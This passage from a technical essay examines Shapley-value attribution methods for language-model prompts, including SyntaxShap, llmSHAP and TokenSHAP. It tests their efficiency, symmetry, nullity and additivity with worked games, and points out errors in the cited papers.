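| 2 | dogs, often | {sleep, dogs}, {sleep, often}, {sleep, dogs, often} |
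| 3 | old | all four words |

The value function v is the probability of whichever next token the model considers most likely after the full sentence. To score word i, the method collects every allowed coalition from the levels above i, plus those on i's own level that leave i out. If there are Nᵢ of these, the score is

φᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) × Σ over these S of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

"Sleep" joins only the empty set. "Dogs" joins three coalitions: the empty set, {sleep} and {sleep, often}. "Old" joins five.

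The Shapley formula weights coalitions by size, but SyntaxShap gives every coalition on the list the same weight.

The restriction also applies to a coalition only before the new word joins it. "Old" joins the empty set and {sleep, often}, so the method has to score "old" by itself and "old often sleep", neither of which is an allowed coalition. If the aim is to avoid showing the model ungrammatical fragments, the formula only partly achieves it.

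SyntaxShap's formula gives every word its own score and grows coalitions by level of the tree, so {sleep, dogs, often} is allowed although it spans two branches. Some descriptions of the method are misleading on this. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), describes coalitions that follow paths in the tree, as does a figure caption in the original paper. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes SyntaxShap as scoring a phrase such as "descending order" as one unit. The earlier *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demirtürk and colleagues, 2022) does build scores for nested parts of a sentence, using a different kind of parse that divides the sentence into phrases.

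SyntaxShap's practical advantage is speed. For twenty words spread evenly over five levels, a simplification that Amara and colleagues also use, it averages over 760 marginal contributions in total, compared with about 10.5 million for exact Shapley values.

A variant, SyntaxShap-W, multiplies each score by 1/l, where l is the word's level. Amara and colleagues reason that words near the top, such as the verb and its subject, should count for more because they are basic to the sentence's structure.

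### Why the scores miss the total

Amara and colleagues give two different reasons why SyntaxShap loses efficiency. In the main text, they attribute the loss to building coalitions from the tree, which would apply to any model. In the appendix, they attribute it to non-monotonicity, which depends on how the model behaves.

To test them, take the shorter sentence "Dogs often sleep". Call the root r ("sleep") and its two children a ("dogs") and b ("often"), and set v(∅) = 0. Writing v(ra) for the value of {r, a}, and so on, the scores are

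φ(r) = v(r)

φ(a) = ⅓ × [ v(a) + v(ra) − v(r) + v(rab) − v(rb) ]

φ(b) = ⅓ × [ v(b) + v(rb) − v(r) + v(rab) − v(ra) ]

and their sum is

v(r)/3 + (v(a) + v(b))/3 + 2v(rab)/3

Efficiency requires the sum to equal v(rab). Three small games show when it does.

| Game | Monotone? | Additive? | Scores of r, a, b | Sum | v(rab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v is 1 for the full sentence only | yes | no | 0, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |
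| v is 1 if any word is present | yes | no | 1, ⅓, ⅓ | 1⅔ | 1 |
| r adds 0.5, a adds −0.2, b adds 0.1 | no | yes | 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The sum is wrong in the first two games, even though adding a word never lowers v, and right in the third, where adding "dogs" always lowers v. Non-monotonicity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the failure, and the appendix's explanation is mistaken.

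The third game comes out right for a reason that applies to every tree. If a word always adds the same amount, any average of its contributions is that amount, whichever coalitions the method leaves out. The errors come from interactions between words. In this tree, the sum is off by exactly

⅓ × [ v(r) + v(a) + v(b) − v(rab) ]

which is one third of the gap between what the words score separately and what they score together. Words that need each other make the total too small, and words that duplicate each other make it too large. Interactions in opposite directions can also cancel, in which case the sum is right by luck.

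The intermediate values don't cancel here as they do in the telescoping proof for the Shapley value. The score of "sleep" adds v(r) in full, but the scores of "dogs" and "often" each subtract only a third of it. v(a) is added with weight ⅓ and never subtracted. The value of the full sentence has a total weight of ⅔, but it should have a weight of 1.

The result can be much worse with deeper trees. Suppose "old" is put back and v is 1 only when all four words are present. "Old" is the only word that the method adds to the other three, and that is one of its five coalitions, so "old" scores ⅕ and the other words score zero. The total is ⅕ instead of 1, even though the game is monotone.

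The main text's explanation is closer to the truth, since the cause is the restricted coalitions combined with interactions between words. It is still incomplete, because a rule can respect the tree and still give values that add up to the total, but SyntaxShap's equal weights prevent this.

SyntaxShap-W has a more basic problem because it distorts scores even when words don't interact. It halves the scores on the second level of the tree, so a preference about which words should matter changes the measurement of their effect. In the additive game it gives 0.5, −0.1 and 0.05, which sum to 0.45 instead of 0.4. "Dogs" lowers the output by 0.2 in every context, but the method reports a drop of only 0.1 because of the word's place in the tree.

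### Symmetry, nullity and additivity

Symmetry holds within a level. Two words on the same level join matching lists of coalitions, so if they make the same difference everywhere, they get the same score. Amara and colleagues leave out the condition that the words make the same difference. They write that any two words on a level "play equal roles and therefore have equal SyntaxShap values", which can't be right, since "dogs" and "often" are on the same level but get −0.2 and 0.1 in the additive game.

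Symmetry fails between words at different levels of the dependency tree. Suppose the full sentence "Dogs often sleep" scores 1 and any smaller set of its words scores 0. The three words are then interchangeable, but the root, "sleep", gets 0 and the other two get ⅓ each.

SyntaxShap satisfies nullity, as does any average of marginal contributions. But an analyst can conclude less from a score of zero than with Shapley values. The root's score is always its effect on an empty prompt, so any effect the main verb has in combination with other words is either included in those words' scores or left out entirely. SyntaxShap can therefore give the root zero even in a monotone game where removing it would lower v from 1 to 0, whereas the Shapley value is never zero in that case.

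Whether additivity holds depends on what one adds. For two fixed value functions v and w, the scores for v + w are the sums of the separate scores, because the formula is a weighted sum of values with the same weights each time. Amara and colleagues, however, state the axiom for two models f and g, and their v depends on the token to which each model assigns the highest probability, which can differ between f and g.

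Suppose a one-word prompt leads f to give "wife" a probability of 0.6 and "friend" 0.3, while g gives "wife" 0.2 and "friend" 0.7. Without the prompt, both models give both tokens a probability of zero. If we explain each model's most likely token, the prompt word scores 0.6 for f and 0.7 for g, which sum to 1.3. In f + g, the top token is "friend", and the word scores only 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0. The scores don't add up because the one for f was for "wife". If the target is fixed at "friend", the word scores 0.3 for f and 0.7 for g, and additivity holds. Ordinary Shapley values would also fail to add up if the target changed, so the failure comes from how the analyst defines v and is not evidence against the averaging rule.

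### Averaging over orders that respect the tree

SyntaxShap says in its appendix that tree-constrained values cannot satisfy two of the four axioms, efficiency and symmetry. But they can satisfy efficiency if we restrict the orders in which words join the coalition and average over the orders that remain.

In "Dogs often sleep", two orders put the root first: r, a, b and r, b, a. Averaging over them gives

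φ(r) = v(r)

φ(a) = ½ × [ v(ra) − v(r) + v(rab) − v(rb) ]

φ(b) = ½ × [ v(rb) − v(r) + v(rab) − v(ra) ]

The attributions sum to v(rab) for any v, because each order runs from the empty set to the full sentence and the intermediate values cancel. When only the full sentence scores 1, the root r gets 0, while a and b get ½ each. The root still gets less than words it is interchangeable with, so this approach gives up symmetry between levels of the tree.

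Amara and colleagues cite a general version of this idea, *Asymmetric Shapley values* by Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), which lets the analyst put any probability distribution on the orders. Every distribution preserves efficiency, nullity and linearity (additivity together with scaling), but symmetry holds only if all orders are equally likely.

Their argument for giving up symmetry concerns redundant inputs. If one input determines another, the two carry the same information and the Shapley value splits the credit equally between them. An analyst who knows that the first causes the second may prefer to give the first all the credit, which is possible by considering only orders in which causes come before effects. Frye and colleagues tried this on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race ahead of the other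 eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value, but with this ordering it received the largest score of any feature, about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. Sex predicts several of the later features, so it receives the credit for the information it shares with them.

That rationale doesn't carry over easily to grammar, because a verb does not cause its subject. The tree order also doesn't consistently favour words near the top of the tree, as SyntaxShap-W was meant to do. The root joins first, so it gets all the credit when any one word is enough and none when all the words are needed. Frye and colleagues also apply their method to time series, where the data come in sequence, and an analyst could treat text the same way by adding words from left to right. With only this order, each word's score is the change in the output when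 that word is added. The scores still sum to the total change, and computing them takes one more model call than there are words.

#### By level, or parent before child

"Respecting the tree" can mean two things once a sentence has three levels. The stricter reading requires all the words at one level to be added before any at the next, while the looser one requires only that each word come after the word it depends on. In "Old dogs often sleep", the stricter rule allows two orders, both ending with "old". The looser rule also allows a third, in which "often" is added last. The table shows how each method handles the game in which v is 1 only for the full sentence.

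| Method | sleep | dogs | often | old | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 1 |
| SyntaxShap | 0 | 0 | 0 | ⅕ | ⅕ |
| Orders that go level by level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Orders that put parent before child | 0 | 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |

The looser rule gives different scores to "dogs" and "often", two interchangeable words on the same level, so it loses even the limited symmetry that SyntaxShap has. The level-by-level rule keeps this symmetry because, within each level, it is the Shapley value of a smaller game in which all the higher words are already present.

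The level-by-level rule therefore satisfies every axiom SyntaxShap satisfies, plus efficiency. It also takes less computation because it never evaluates a coalition outside the allowed set. For twenty words spread evenly over five levels, it evaluates v on 76 coalitions, compared with 676 for SyntaxShap, which also evaluates the coalitions formed when a lower-level word joins an incomplete set of higher-level words. There seems to be no axiomatic or computational reason to prefer the original formula.

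Faigle and Kern (1992) introduced the value that counts all admissible orders equally, in *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints*. According to van den Brink and Dietz, in *Power Measures and Solutions for Games under Precedence Constraints*, the original characterisation used efficiency, linearity, nullity and a condition called hierarchical strength. Hierarchical strength applies to games in which every member of a certain group must be present. It sets each member's share to the fraction of admissible orders in which that member is the last of the group to join. In the table, "old" completes the sentence in two of the three orders and "often" in one.

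#### Adding preferences without losing the total

The Priority-Aware Shapley Value of Lee and colleagues combines a partial order like this one with a positive weight λ for each player. A larger weight makes a player more likely to join late. The method works backwards through each possible order of joining. At each position, it divides the weight of the player who joined there by the average weight of all the players who could have been last at that point. The probability of the order is proportional to the product of these ratios.

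If "old" has a weight of 3 in the four-word sentence and every other word has a weight of 1, the two candidates for the final position, "old" and "often", have an average weight of 2. The ratio of the last word's weight to this average is 1.5 for each of the two orders that end with "old" and 0.5 for the one that ends with "often". All the other ratios are 1, so the three orders have probabilities of 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. In the game where only the full sentence scores 1, "old" therefore gets 6/7 and "often" gets 1/7.

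The scores still sum to 1. SyntaxShap-W applies its preference by multiplying the finished scores, so they no longer sum to the required total, even for additive games. Here the preference changes only the contexts in which the method tests a word, so a word that always adds 0.2 scores 0.2 regardless of its weight.

As the weight of "old" grows without limit, the order ending in "often" stops contributing, leaving the level-by-level rule. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that when no other player has to come after a given player, giving that player an extreme weight has the same effect as adding a rule that places it after the others that could have come last.

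Lee and colleagues also correct a detail in the theory. Frye and colleagues write that asymmetric Shapley values are the only ones that satisfy efficiency, linearity and nullity. Following a 1988 theorem by the game theorist Robert Weber, Lee and colleagues add the requirement that no player gets a negative score in a monotone game. An example with two words shows why this is needed. Suppose the order a, b has a weight of 1.5 and the order b, a has a weight of −0.5. The weights sum to 1, so all three axioms hold. But in the monotone game where v is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, a gets −0.5 and b gets 1.5. The role of monotone games in this theory is therefore to exclude negative weights on orders.

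One more axiom is enough to make a value respect a given partial order. It applies to games where v is 1 whenever a certain group is present and that group includes everything its members depend on. In such a game, only members that no other member depends on may receive credit. This is why "sleep" and "dogs" get zero in the last two rows of the table. It is doubtful that the rule is desirable for text, because "sleep" is as necessary to the sentence as "old".

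#### Cost, and mistakes in the tree

The number of admissible orders grows quickly, but many of them are equivalent for a given word. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) group the orders in which the same features precede the one being scored, because that feature's contribution is the same in each. For "old", the three parent-before-child orders form two groups. In Child, a standard medical test network, about 741 billion orders reduce to roughly 2,000 groups per feature. Their exact algorithm works when the graph is a tree with a single root, such as a dependency tree. The grouping depends only on the tree, so an analyst can reuse it with another model.

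The savings are greatest for shallow trees with few branches. For wide trees, Companeetz and colleagues sample orders instead. With 1,000 samples on Child, the average relative error was about 8%.

The tree may also be wrong. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that spaCy sometimes produces arguable parses and does less well in languages other than English, so they recommend SyntaxShap only for English sentences without convoluted grammar. Their method also handles one sentence at a time. For longer texts, they suggest building a separate tree for each sentence, though this may miss connections between sentences.

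Lee and colleagues measured how much a misplaced link matters on census data similar to Frye's, by adding or deleting one link at a time in a graph of twelve features. Most changes moved the scores by less than 5% in relative terms, but a few links had a much larger effect. This result may not hold for sentences, where trees are deeper and words interact more. It is easy to run the same test on a sentence by changing the doubtful link, recomputing the scores and checking whether the explanation changes.

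### What the 2024 experiments measured

Amara and colleagues tested SyntaxShap on GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and Mistral 7B (7 billion). Both are very small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They used three collections of short English sentences. Generics contains general statements, ROCStories contains lines from everyday stories, and Negation pairs sentences with their negated versions. The researchers removed the last token of each sentence and had the model predict it. They excluded any sentence containing a word that the model's tokenizer splits, since the parser works with whole words.

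One of the paper's measures, div@10, is based on the model's ten most likely next tokens after the full sentence. It is the total probability those tokens lose when the lower-scoring half of the words is hidden. A lower value is better, because a good explanation should identify the words that the prediction depends on.

| Model | Data | SyntaxShap | Shapley values | How computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
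| Mistral 7B | Negation | 0.499 | 0.684 | sampled |
| GPT-2 | Negation | 0.273 | 0.251 | sampled |
| GPT-2 | Generics | 0.512 | 0.518 | all coalitions |
| GPT-2 | ROCStories | 0.497 | 0.517 | all coalitions |

The last two rows come from an earlier version of the paper, which left Negation out of this test. On GPT-2, the differences are small and go in both directions. The one large difference is on Mistral 7B, where the sampled Shapley values did worse than ranking the words at random, a strange result for any method that measures the model's behaviour. In the earlier version, Shapley values computed from all coalitions did about as well as SyntaxShap on Mistral 7B, for sentences of fewer than ten tokens. The 0.684 is more likely to come from the sampling, or some detail of how it was run, than from the Shapley axioms. Negation sentences average 5.5 tokens, so exact values would have needed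 only a few dozen model calls per sentence.

One weakness of div@10 is that increases and decreases in probability can cancel out. If hiding words lowers the probability of "wife" by 0.3 and raises that of "friend" by 0.3, and both are among the ten tokens, div@10 is zero even though the prediction has changed. With a non-monotone model, a subset of words can also score better than the full sentence, by leaving out words that were lowering the ten tokens' total probability.

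Even a perfect version of this test could not show whether efficiency is worth having, because it uses only the ranking of the words. For any set of scores, adding the same amount to every score makes them sum to the right total without changing the ranking. The SyntaxShap scores 0, ⅓ and ⅓ fall short by ⅓, so adding 1/9 to each gives 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, which sum to 1. The experimenters would still keep the same half of the words. The correction breaks nullity instead, since a word with no effect would now get 1/9. Amara and colleagues make a related point in their defence when they cite Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, who argue that the Shapley axioms can work against feature selection.

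The earlier version also tested whether scores make sense when a model ignores a negation, as when it continues "A father is not a" with "father". In such cases, the negation should rank low. SyntaxShap ranked it third or lower in 80% of the 15 cases, against 60% for Shapley values from all coalitions, a difference of only three sentences.

A more recent paper, *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), does test the total. It scores the parts of a "skill", a document of rules, examples and scripts that tells an AI agent how to do a type of task. Some parts depend on others, as when a rule refers to a script. The paper's method, SkillSV, adds each part only after the parts it depends on, and it keeps the parts of a section together. This is the same remedy as for SyntaxShap, but it is better justified here, because an agent can't follow an instruction to run a missing script,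 whereas a language model can still process a fragment like "often sleep".

Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on four benchmarks and compared the sum of the scores with the improvement that the skill's contents brought.

| Benchmark | Measured improvement | Sum of SkillSV scores | Sum of leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 0.150 | 0.146 | −0.125 |
| OfficeQA | 0.198 | 0.188 | 0.875 |
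| Spreadsheet | 0.500 | 0.479 | −0.500 |
| ALFWorld | 0.050 | 0.052 | −0.500 |

The leave-one-out score removes a part along with everything that depends on it. The SkillSV sums are within 5% of the measured improvement. In theory they should match it exactly, because the contributions in each order add up to the full improvement, but the experimenters tried each order on only eight tasks and stopped early once a partial skill came within 0.05 of the full one. This is good evidence that restricting the orders preserves efficiency in practice, with a current model and interacting pieces of text.

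Li and colleagues also removed parts in order from the lowest score upwards, and performance held up better than when they used leave-one-out scores, another model's judgement or a random order. In a separate test, an editor that saw the scores cut the skills to 69% of their length on average, with a mean loss of 1.3 percentage points. On LiveMath the score fell by 4.8 points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 14.5 to a gain of 4.8, so their description of the cuts as lossless overstates the result. They did not compare SkillSV with ordinary Shapley values over all coalitions, so the experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from respecting the dependencies and how much from testing each part in many contexts.

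## llmSHAP: answers that change from one run to the next

Li and colleagues' totals were slightly off because they estimated the value of each partial skill from a few attempts. The same problem arises with a single prompt, because a language model usually picks each token at random according to its computed probabilities, so two calls with the same text can return different answers. The telescoping proof of efficiency requires v(S) to be a fixed number, but here it can vary between calls.

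Naudot and colleagues study this problem in the llmSHAP paper, where they score whole answers. In their experiment, the features are a patient's symptoms, and the model has to name the most likely disease. Its answer to the full list of symptoms is the reference. The model then answers again for each coalition, with only those symptoms in the prompt. A second, smaller model converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The value of a coalition is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its answer and the reference answer, which is 1 if the two answers are identical.

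This value function measures agreement with the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is right. If a misleading symptom causes a wrong diagnosis, removing it changes the answer and lowers the similarity, so the symptom gets a positive leave-one-out score. The score would be negative if v were the probability of the correct disease. The similarity game can still be non-monotone. For example, if the full list leads to "influenza", adding "rash" to "fever" alone might change the answer to "measles" and lower the similarity.

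The reference answer is randomly sampled. If a model sometimes answers influenza and sometimes a cold, the reference, and therefore the game, can change from one run to the next. An analyst who wants to explain a particular answer can avoid this by using that answer as the reference in every run, as the calculations below assume.

### Four methods and their axioms

Naudot and colleagues write h(S) for the number they get from coalition S. This number can be the score of one answer or the average score of several. They compare four ways of turning these numbers into attributions, and the table gives their verdicts.

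| Method | Where the values come from | Efficiency | Symmetry | Nullity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws | A new answer each time the Shapley formula needs a value | no | yes | yes |
| Cached draws | One stored answer per coalition | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window | Shapley values within a few neighbouring features, averaged | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | The full prompt and each prompt with one feature missing | no | yes | yes |

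With ten features, drawing a fresh output every time a value is needed takes 10,240 model calls, because the formula needs 512 pairs of values for each feature. Caching cuts this to 1,024, one for each coalition. A sliding window of three features involves 36 different coalitions, and leave-one-out involves 11.

The proof for cached draws is short. Once the cache holds one number for every coalition, those numbers define an ordinary value function, so Shapley's theorem applies. The other verdicts need more checking.

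### Fresh draws and the total

Take two features, a and b. With fresh draws, the scores are

φ(a) = ½ × [ h₁(a) − h₁(∅) + h₁(ab) − h₁(b) ]

φ(b) = ½ × [ h₂(b) − h₂(∅) + h₂(ab) − h₂(a) ]

where the subscripts mark separate answers to the same prompt. If h₁(a) equalled h₂(a), the two would cancel in the sum. They generally differ, and so do the two draws for b, so the sum contains leftover terms. This is the argument Naudot and colleagues give against efficiency. It makes no use of whether adding a feature raises or lowers v.

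Suppose the draws are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.05. The sum contains eight draws, each multiplied by ½ or −½, so its variance is 8 × ¼ × 0.05² = 0.005 and its standard deviation is about 0.07. The sum therefore typically differs by about 0.07 from the expected total, which is the average full-prompt value minus the average empty-prompt value.

Naudot and colleagues add that repeated sampling steadies the scores but "does not restore efficiency". That is correct if efficiency means exact equality in every run. On average, though, the sum of the scores is exactly right even with one draw per evaluation, because every draw of h(S) has the same expected value and the scores are weighted sums of draws. Averaging more draws reduces the error around that average to about 0.022 with ten draws per evaluation and 0.007 with a hundred.

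Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, state the general result that, for games with random payoffs, the Shapley values of the average game equal the average of the individual games' Shapley values. Efficiency therefore holds in expectation, because the average game is an ordinary game with fixed values.

The argument against efficiency also undermines the verdict on symmetry. Suppose "fever" alone and "cough" alone always score exactly 0.70, while the scores for the empty and full prompts vary. If the draws for "fever" are 0.40 for the empty prompt and 0.96 for the full one, its value is ½ × (0.30 + 0.26) = 0.28. If the separate draws for "cough" are 0.44 and 0.92, its value is ½ × (0.26 + 0.22) = 0.24. The two symptoms are interchangeable but get different values. The paper's proof treats values computed from fresh draws as exact Shapley values of a single function h, but no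 such function exists when each calculation uses its own draws. Symmetry, like efficiency, holds here only on average.

Nullity does hold in the literal sense that a feature's score is zero if every contribution the method measures for it is zero. Naudot and colleagues describe nullity and symmetry as "if observed, then guaranteed" properties, and concede that the condition may rarely occur in practice. It will almost never occur when similarity scores vary from answer to answer.

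#### Getting an exact total from random answers

The paper's definitions allow caching and repeated sampling to be combined, although it presents them as separate design choices. An analyst can average ten answers per coalition and store the average. The stored averages form a fixed value function, so efficiency holds exactly. They are also closer to the expected values than single draws are.

Another way is to collect answers one ordering at a time. For the order a, b, the analyst asks for one answer to the empty prompt, one to a alone and one to the full prompt. The contribution of a is the second value minus the first, and the contribution of b is the third minus the second, so together they sum to the third minus the first. The next ordering gets three new answers. After averaging over orderings, the scores sum exactly to the average full-prompt draw minus the average empty-prompt draw,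 even if a coalition's answer changes between orderings. Each ordering requires one more call than there are features.

Covert and Lee's estimators constrain the estimated Shapley values to sum to the required total. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression, fitting an additive function to the values of sampled coalitions under the constraint that the coefficients sum to v(N) − v(∅). For random games, Covert and Lee first calculate the average values of the full and empty coalitions, then use the difference between these averages as the required sum.

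In their unbiased version, the constraint changes every score by the same amount. If the unconstrained scores of ten words sum to 0.53 and the total is 0.50, each word's score drops by 0.003. The sum is correct no matter how few coalitions the analyst samples, so a correct sum is weak evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

### What caching leaves random

Caching guarantees that the scores add up to the difference between the stored answers for the full and empty prompts, but it doesn't bring the scores closer to their expected values. Each feature's score uses every coalition exactly once, whether the draws are fresh or cached, so it is equally noisy under both methods. The table gives standard deviations around the expected values, again for independent draws with a standard deviation of 0.05.

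| Features | One feature's score, either method | Sum of scores, fresh | Sum of scores, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.058 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.071 |

With more than two features, the sum from fresh draws is closer to the expected total than the sum from cached answers. Without the cache, the method queries the full and empty prompts once for every feature, which averages out some of the noise, while the cache keeps a single answer to each. But fresh draws for ten features need ten times as many calls. Using the same 10,240 calls to cache ten answers per coalition would reduce the error in the sum to 0.022 and the error in each score to about 0.003.

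Consider next a word that has no effect on the model. Let a matter and b be irrelevant, so that the answers have the same distribution with b as without it. One run might store these values:

| Coalition | Stored value |
|---|---|
| ∅ | 0.42 |
| {b} | 0.47 |
| {a} | 0.93 |
| {a, b} | 0.96 |

Then φ(a) = ½ × (0.51 + 0.49) = 0.50 and φ(b) = ½ × (0.05 + 0.03) = 0.04. They sum to 0.54, which is 0.96 − 0.42, so efficiency holds. Nullity also holds formally, because b is not null in the stored game. But b's score of 0.04 is due to chance, and another run could easily give −0.04. If the noise follows a normal distribution, b's score will be further than 0.05 from zero in about one run in three.

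Naudot and colleagues warn that caching may make the model look less random than it is in use, but the examples in llmSHAP's *Tutorials*, the software's documentation, switch the cache on. The examples also let the user keep some words in every prompt, such as "In", "is" and "the" in a question about the Eiffel Tower. In this example, the scores divide up the difference in value between the full question and a prompt containing only those three words, so someone checking efficiency should use the three-word prompt as the baseline, not an empty prompt.

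Game theorists have met the same ambiguity about null players. *On convexity and solution concepts in cooperative interval games* (2018) deals with games in which each coalition's payoff is known only as a range. It defines a "total null" player as one who adds nothing however the uncertainty is resolved, and its nullity axiom gives such players exactly zero. Under that axiom and versions of the other three, an ordinary null player gets a range centred on zero. The irrelevant word b is like an ordinary null player, since its score averages zero but can be positive or negative.

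Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, make each score a random variable. They work with Gaussian processes, which give a probability distribution for every prediction. They restate symmetry, efficiency and linearity as equalities between random variables that must hold for every draw, and prove that the only rule satisfying them is the Shapley formula with random payoffs in place of fixed ones. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) points out that the ordinary Shapley value is the special case in which every payoff is certain.

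For a language model, one filled cache is one realisation of such a random game. Filling the cache several times and reporting the mean and spread of each word's score would show that b is probably irrelevant. The spread has to be calculated from the scores themselves because, as Chau and colleagues prove, the variance of a feature's score is not the Shapley value of the game in which v(S) is the variance of coalition S. In the two-word example, if every coalition has a variance of 0.0025, that second game is constant and b gets zero, although the variance of b's score is 0.0025.

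The variance formula also suggests a remedy, because it includes the covariances between coalitions. If the model uses the same random numbers to pick tokens for every coalition, an irrelevant word doesn't change the answer, and its score is exactly zero in every run. This requires control over the sampling, which analysts have when they run a model on their own hardware but often lack with a commercial model.

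### A window that slides over the text

Even with caching, the number of coalitions doubles with each feature. The sliding-window method limits this by computing Shapley values within a few neighbouring features at a time. With features a, b, c, d and a window of two, the windows are {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}. Each feature's final score is its average over the windows that contain it. A window of one gives leave-one-out scores, and a window as long as the text gives the exact Shapley value.

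Algorithm 3 in the paper keeps every feature outside the window in the prompt, but the proof that the method violates efficiency and symmetry uses numbers calculated without those features. The game in the proof assigns a value of 1 to {a, b} and to {b, c}, 2 to the set of all four features, and 0 to every other subset.

| Window | Always present | Scores in the paper's proof | Scores from Algorithm 3 |
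|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | c, d | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| {b, c} | a, d | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| {c, d} | a, b | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Final scores of a, b, c, d | | ½, ½, ¼, 0 | 1, 1, ¾, ½ |

In the last window, the algorithm starts from {a, b}, which is worth 1. Adding c lowers the value to 0, and then adding d raises it to 2. So c contributes −1 when it is added first. It contributes 2 when it is added second, which makes its average ½. The corrected scores sum to 3¼ instead of 2. Features a and c are interchangeable in this game, but a scores 1 and c scores ¾. The correction changes all four of the paper's final scores but not its conclusion.

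The axioms can also fail in a monotone game, so the falls in v in this non-monotone game are not to blame. Let v be 1 when a, b and c are all present and 0 otherwise, so that d never matters. The first two windows give their members ½ each. In the third, a and b are always present, so adding c is enough to raise v to 1, and c gets 1. The final scores are ½, ½, ¾ and 0. They sum to 1¾ instead of 1, and c gets more than a and b although all three are interchangeable, so only nullity holds.

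The extra credit for c depends on its place in the list. If d came first instead of last, a would get ¾ and c would get ½, even if the model's answers stayed the same. This is awkward for symptoms, which are usually listed in an arbitrary order.

Within any one window, the scores sum to the value of the full text minus its value without that window. Errors arise when the method averages scores across windows that began from different coalitions. As with SyntaxShap's coalitions from a parse tree, these errors come from interactions between features, so in an additive game every window gives the correct scores.

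The distance between features also affects their scores. Suppose a medical note mentions "fever" at the start and "high temperature" at the end, and either is enough for the diagnosis. A window of three never contains both, so the method always tests each with the other present and gives both zero. The exact Shapley value would divide the credit between them.

### By how much leave-one-out scores miss the total

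The paper's counterexample for leave-one-out has two features that are worth 1 together and nothing separately. Removing either one reduces the value to 0, so each scores 1 and the scores sum to 2. If either feature alone is instead enough to give a value of 1, removing one changes nothing and the scores sum to 0. The correct sum is 1 in both games, and both are monotone, meaning that adding a feature never lowers the value.

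The blocks from Dubey's uniqueness argument give the exact error. Removing any member of a group T destroys the block of value c that its members share, so leave-one-out credits the full c to every one of them instead of dividing it. The leave-one-out scores therefore exceed the correct total by

Σ over groups T of (|T| − 1) × c

In the Upstart example, the only shared block was the −0.07 for "AI" and "lending", so the leave-one-out scores for technology summed to 0.25 instead of 0.32. Larger groups can cause larger errors, since a block shared by five words counts five times. The error disappears when the words don't interact, or when the effects of positive and negative blocks happen to offset each other.

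### TokenSHAP, the earlier sampling method

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) had already scored words by how much whole answers change. It compares answers using TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives rarer words more weight, so a paraphrase can look like a different answer. The method always tests each version of the prompt with one word missing, plus a random sample of other word combinations. A word's score is the average similarity for combinations that include it minus the average for those that don't. *mllm-shap*, by Muszyński, Pozorski and Ganzha, extends the approach to models that process speech as well as text.

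Even with every combination included, the method's formula weights all coalitions equally instead of by size. Apart from how the method treats the empty prompt, it therefore computes the Banzhaf index rather than the Shapley values its name suggests. The Banzhaf index is generally not efficient.

The departure is larger with few samples. Suppose the method tests only the prompts with one word missing, and for a three-word prompt the similarities are 0.4 without the first word, 0.7 without the second and 1.0 without the third. The first word appears in two of these prompts, whose average is 0.85, so its score is 0.85 − 0.4 = 0.45. The second word gets 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, and the third gets 0.55 − 1.0 = −0.45. The third word has a large negative score even though removing it changed nothing, and the second scores zero even though removing it lowered the similarity to 0.7. The scores always sum to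 zero because each word is in effect compared with the average word. They can still be used to rank the words, but they no longer satisfy nullity or efficiency.

The paper's pseudocode, if read literally, covers only this case, because it caps the number of combinations at the number of words. This is presumably a misprint, since the experiments vary the size of the random sample. Either way, a final step discards the original total by normalising the scores to make them comparable between prompts.

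Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts, on the reasonable assumption that these should get low scores. TokenSHAP scored the original words 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. The gap was 0.019 when another language model rated the words' importance, and 0.017 when the scores were random, although random scores should give a gap close to zero. TokenSHAP did best, but random scores produced a gap about half as large as its own.

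Horovicz and Goldshmidt list an "assumption of additivity" among the method's limitations. By this they mean that Shapley values assume words contribute separately, and so may mislead when words interact. This confuses the additivity axiom, which allows any amount of interaction between words, with an additive value function, in which each word does contribute separately.

### Where additivity does its work

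Naudot and colleagues set additivity aside, but averaging random answers relies on it. If an analyst fills the cache ten times, computes Shapley scores each time and averages them, additivity (with the scaling that linearity adds) guarantees the same result as averaging the ten values for each coalition first. Covert and Lee's result about average games depends on this property. The guarantee does not extend to other ways of combining answers. If h(S) is the median of ten scores, or records whether most of the ten answers were right, averaging the Shapley scores from separate runs explains a different game.

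Additivity is also useful for answers of more than one token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the earlier tokens, so the answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum as the quantity to explain. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes how to score the question's tokens for one answer token at a time. The analyst adds the answer so far to the prompt and keeps it fixed while removing tokens from the question. A question of eight tokens and an answer of six then give 48 scores. By additivity, a question token's score for the whole answer is the sum of its six scores.

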